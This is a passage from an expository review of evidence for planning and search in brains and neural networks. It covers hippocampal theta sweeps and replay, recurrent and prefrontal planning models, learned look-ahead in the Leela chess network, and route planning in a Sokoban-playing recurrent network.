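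*Decoding Medial Entorhinal Cortical Dynamics Produces Planning‐Like Alternations in Hippocampal theta Sequences* (Nakano, Barry and Clopath, 2026) shows in simulation how such sweeps could look like planning. A simulated rat ran along a T-shaped maze while sweeps went out 20 degrees to the left and right, regardless of the walls. The decoder could only output positions on the track, so it read a sweep to the left as movement into the left arm. The decoded activity looked as if the rat were considering both arms in turn, although nothing in the model represented a choice.

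Nakano and colleagues then reanalyzed recordings from a real rat. Its hippocampal sweeps alternated at the fork, but also on the way back, when the rules allowed only one correct turn, and at a corner with only one way to go. Matching entorhinal cells fired first, by about 30 to 40 milliseconds at the fork. These findings make it much less likely that alternation is a special sign of deliberation, although the recordings came from a single animal. They don't rule out a role in decisions, since a rat could scan its surroundings all the time and use the results only when it has a choice.

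Newer work suggests that the scan can adapt to what the animal needs. In *Adaptive modulation of theta sweeps in the brain's navigation circuit*, Vollan, Schellenberger and colleagues studied whether sweeps change with moment-to-moment demands. Mesa (2026) reports in *New findings begin to resolve theta sweep debate* that when an animal chases food on a string, its sweeps map out the path toward the food. Sweeps that follow a goal are more useful for planning than a fixed scan, but an animal could follow food this way without comparing paths.

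The sweeps might serve learning rather than choice. Each sweep takes about a tenth of a second to cover a path that takes seconds to run, and that interval is short enough for the connections between the cells to strengthen. Nakano and colleagues cite several experiments in which disrupting these sequences impaired memory formation.

The same question arises for replay, in which cells rapidly repeat a sequence of earlier experiences. *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation* (Wimmer, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports signs that replay serves both planning and memory preservation in people. Before a choice, replay of possible paths was stronger when planning was more useful. After people learned the result, replay favored paths they had visited less often recently, as we would expect if it helps to preserve fading memories. The timing of a sequence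 may therefore indicate its function better than its content does.

### A network that learns when to imagine a path

In *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024) built a small recurrent network that can either move or imagine moving. It plays a game on a four-by-four grid with walls, where it first has to find a hidden goal. The game then moves it to random places, and it has to get back to the goal as often as it can before 20 seconds run out. A real step takes 400 milliseconds of game time, while an imagined path of up to eight steps takes 120.

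To imagine a path, the network picks a move, predicts where it would lead, picks another from there, and so on. It then receives the list of imagined moves as input, along with its own prediction of whether they reached the goal. The researchers built in this ability, but the network had to learn when to use it.

After training, the network simulated a path on about 30% of its turns, mostly when it was far from the goal or had just landed in a new place. The 94 people who played the same game also thought longest in those situations. The match with individual thinking times was modest, with a correlation of 0.19, or 0.07 after controlling for distance to the goal.

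Experiments on the network show that the imagined paths affect its choices. When Jensen and colleagues made it imagine more paths before setting off, it needed fewer steps to reach the goal, and it kept improving up to at least 15 paths. The improvement was much smaller when they withheld the contents of the paths. An imagined path that reached the goal made the network more likely to take that path's first step, while one that failed made the network less likely to do so.

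This is a serial search even in the narrow sense, because the network generates steps, evaluates where they lead and changes its choice accordingly. It also needs little memory. The network receives one imagined path at a time, and anything it keeps from earlier paths has to fit into the activity of 100 units. De Groot's chess players searched in a similar way. However, the network searches serially because its designers built it to, so it isn't evidence of whether training alone would produce a serial search.

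Jensen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in earlier recordings of rats. The rats had to return repeatedly to a home location in a maze, and both the home and the walls changed between sessions. While the rats stood still, their replays tended to avoid the current walls and to pass through the current home more often than other places. When a replay reached home without crossing a wall, the rat was more likely to set off in the direction of the replay's first step. In series of three or more replays, the later ones were more likely to reach home.

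These results fit the model, but they don't show that replays guide the rats. A rat that already knows the way may replay a good path and then take it. Rats may also stop replaying once they have found a good path. Trials with three replays would then be mostly those in which the first two had failed, making the third look better by comparison.

### A whole path at once

*A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex*, a later paper by Jensen and other colleagues, gives a more parallel account. The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is important for planning and decisions. In the theory, it has a separate group of neurons for each place at each future moment. One group might stand for "at the fork in two steps" and another for "at the fork in three steps". Connections link places that are one step apart, and an input marks where and when rewards will be available. The groups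 influence one another until the activity settles on a single path, with the groups for all its steps active at the same time.

This avoids listing paths. On a grid with 16 places, planning eight steps ahead requires 16 × 8 = 128 groups, whereas four possible moves at each step make 4⁸ = 65,536 sequences. The process resembles parallel constraint satisfaction, so it counts as general-purpose search only under Wentworth's broad definition, and only for goals of being in a given place at a given time.

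The network can adapt to a new goal location without changing its connections, because only the reward input changes. Jensen and colleagues also trained ordinary recurrent networks on planning tasks, and these developed a similar arrangement with a few differences, such as direct links between moments several steps apart.

Both reviewers of the paper questioned the reward input, which specifies which places will be rewarding at which times. Something has to compute that input, and one reviewer suspected that it already contains most of the plan. The other noted that the examples involve only short plans with few options. The first objection matters more here, because the network has little left to search for if the input already specifies where to be at each moment.

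The two models can both be true. *Skipping ahead* (Robinson and Brandon, 2021) discusses recordings in which both the prefrontal cortex and the hippocampus represented different future paths on alternating theta cycles. A brain could therefore hold many steps of one path in parallel and still represent the paths one at a time. If so, adding steps to a plan would strain working memory less than adding plans to compare.

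### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero, one of the strongest chess engines, normally combines a neural network with a program that searches through future positions. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the program. The network processes each position in a single pass and assigns a probability to every legal move, yet it has a rating of over 2,600 on the chess site Lichess. It is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It processes each of the 64 squares as a language model processes a token, except that every square can attend to every other.

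The team started with 900,000 puzzles that have a single winning move. They removed the puzzles that Leela got wrong. They also removed those that a weaker version of Leela could solve, because these might not require look-ahead. This left about 22,500. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If we count each player's turn as one move, the rook goes to h4 on the third move. A network that looks ahead should need information about h4 to choose the knight move.

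To test this, Jenner and colleagues made small changes to each position that altered Leela's choice but had little effect on the weaker network's. They then ran Leela on the original position, but replaced its activations at one square with those from the changed position. They measured how much this lowered the log odds of the correct move,

ln(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the probability that Leela gives that move. In the table, the right-hand column shows what each drop would mean for a move that started at 50%.

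| Change inside Leela | Probability of the correct move |
|---|---|
| Replace the activations at the third move's square in layer 10 | Falls to 13% on average |
| Do the same at whichever ordinary square has most effect | Falls to 37% on average |
| Remove one attention link, from the third move's square to the first move's | Falls to 18% or less in over 10% of puzzles |
| Hide the effects of the third move from the heads that track that type of piece | Falls to 18% or less in 60% of puzzles |

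"Ordinary" here excludes the first move's square and the square the researchers had changed. The attention link in the third row is one of about 1.5 million numbers and belongs to a head in layer 12. Information at the third move's square matters most just before that layer, and information at the first move's square matters most after it. Leela therefore seems to compute something about the third move and then use it to choose the first.

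The heads in the last row follow the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. Jenner and colleagues found 78 of them among the network's 360 heads, spread fairly evenly over the layers. This fits the prediction in *Searching for Search* that a network without loops has to learn the same operation several times at different depths, although these heads probably also serve simpler functions.

A probe given the first move identified the third move's square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of Leela. The 92% figure applies only to difficult puzzles that Leela had solved. In 83% of these puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The results were weaker for the other puzzles, so some of this machinery may be specialized for sacrifices.

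Jenner and colleagues traced only one line of play per puzzle and did not test whether Leela compares different lines, which they would call search. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended their work and found that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, using similar mechanisms for different distances. Its look-ahead also covered more than one sequence of moves, although it varied a lot with the position.

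This brings Leela closer to search, but the evidence for seriality still covers only the steps within a line. To show that Leela considers candidate lines one at a time, researchers would have to find that different lines become important in successive layers. With only 15 layers, the network could not consider many lines that way.

Look-ahead also doesn't always determine the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes puzzles that Leela "forgets", finding the right move partway through the network but choosing another by the end. The study repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on these puzzles and concluded that look-ahead still works, but learned preferences override it.

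### Strong chess without a search program

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a transformer to predict how Stockfish, a chess engine that searches, would evaluate each possible move. The transformer then played at grandmaster level by choosing the move with the best predicted evaluation, without a separate search program.

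The result shows only that strong chess doesn't require search outside the network. Jenner and colleagues point out that the transformer is similar to Leela in design and strength, so it may also have learned to look ahead internally. Or it could rely on an enormous number of learned patterns. Finding out would require interventions like those on Leela.

The training method doesn't settle the question either. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes the work as distilling a search-based algorithm into a transformer. The transformer learned from the results of Stockfish's searches, but its training data didn't include the positions Stockfish examined during those searches. Leela's network also learned from search results, through games in which an earlier version used a search program. Neither network is therefore an example of look-ahead arising without search in training.

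### Plans that grow from both ends

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes onto targets in a warehouse. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner may make the level impossible. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues trained a recurrent network to play it by trial and error, without giving it a search program or a model of the game. The network solved more levels when it had to wait a few steps before its first move.

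Waiting gives the network no new information about the level, so the benefit must come from extra computation. Filler tokens have a similar effect on some language models, but they add only parallel computation. The Sokoban network feeds its activity back into the same layers at every step, so waiting also adds serial computation.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that a network of this kind sometimes walked in circles at the start of a level while its plan got longer and better. It had learned to do this because training rewarded the extra time to plan. The plan predicted the network's actions about 50 steps ahead, and interventions confirmed that it affected those actions.

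Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined how such a plan forms. For each square, their probes could read the direction from which the player would step onto it and the direction in which a box would leave it. When they added a different route to the activations, the network tended to follow it. The plans appeared at the same stage of training as the network's ability to benefit from extra time.

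The planning process strongly resembled a parallel search from both ends, with parts of a route growing forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. This can greatly reduce the number of possibilities to search. If every step offers three options in either direction, a six-step route has 3⁶ = 729 possible versions, but each three-step half has only 27.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) traces this process to particular parts of the network. Some parts store the direction in which a box will be pushed from each square, and the connections between them extend the route one square at a time. When a route runs into an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases its last few steps, so an alternative can replace it. This serves the same purpose as backtracking, although the network never returns to an earlier state.

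The Sokoban network comes closer than Leela to search in the narrow sense, because researchers can follow partial routes as they grow, fail and are replaced by others. The process is serial in that each extension depends on the one before, but several routes develop at once. The network builds these routes on a map of the whole board, with room for a plan at every square, so it doesn't have to consider one candidate at a time.

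### Changing the goal

Each of these networks plans in a single domain, and few of the experiments changed a network's goal. Taufeeque and colleagues got their network to work on much larger Sokoban levels than those in its training, and Bush and colleagues changed its route, but the goal was always to get boxes onto targets. The researchers who looked inside Leela changed its activations and the positions it was given, but not its goal. Leela has no goal input, so to make it play for stalemate, for example, someone would have to find and alter the part of the network that evaluates future positions. It isn't clear that such a separate part exists.

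Jensen and colleagues' first network passed a test of retargeting. The goal and the walls changed from game to game, and the network had trained on at most 3% of the 270 million possible combinations. With its weights fixed, it found each new goal and returned to it by nearly the shortest route. The rats' replays similarly shifted to each new home. In both cases, though, the new goal was only a new place. The network needed eight million practice games to learn this one kind of task, while the people in the experiment could play as soon as they had read the instructions.
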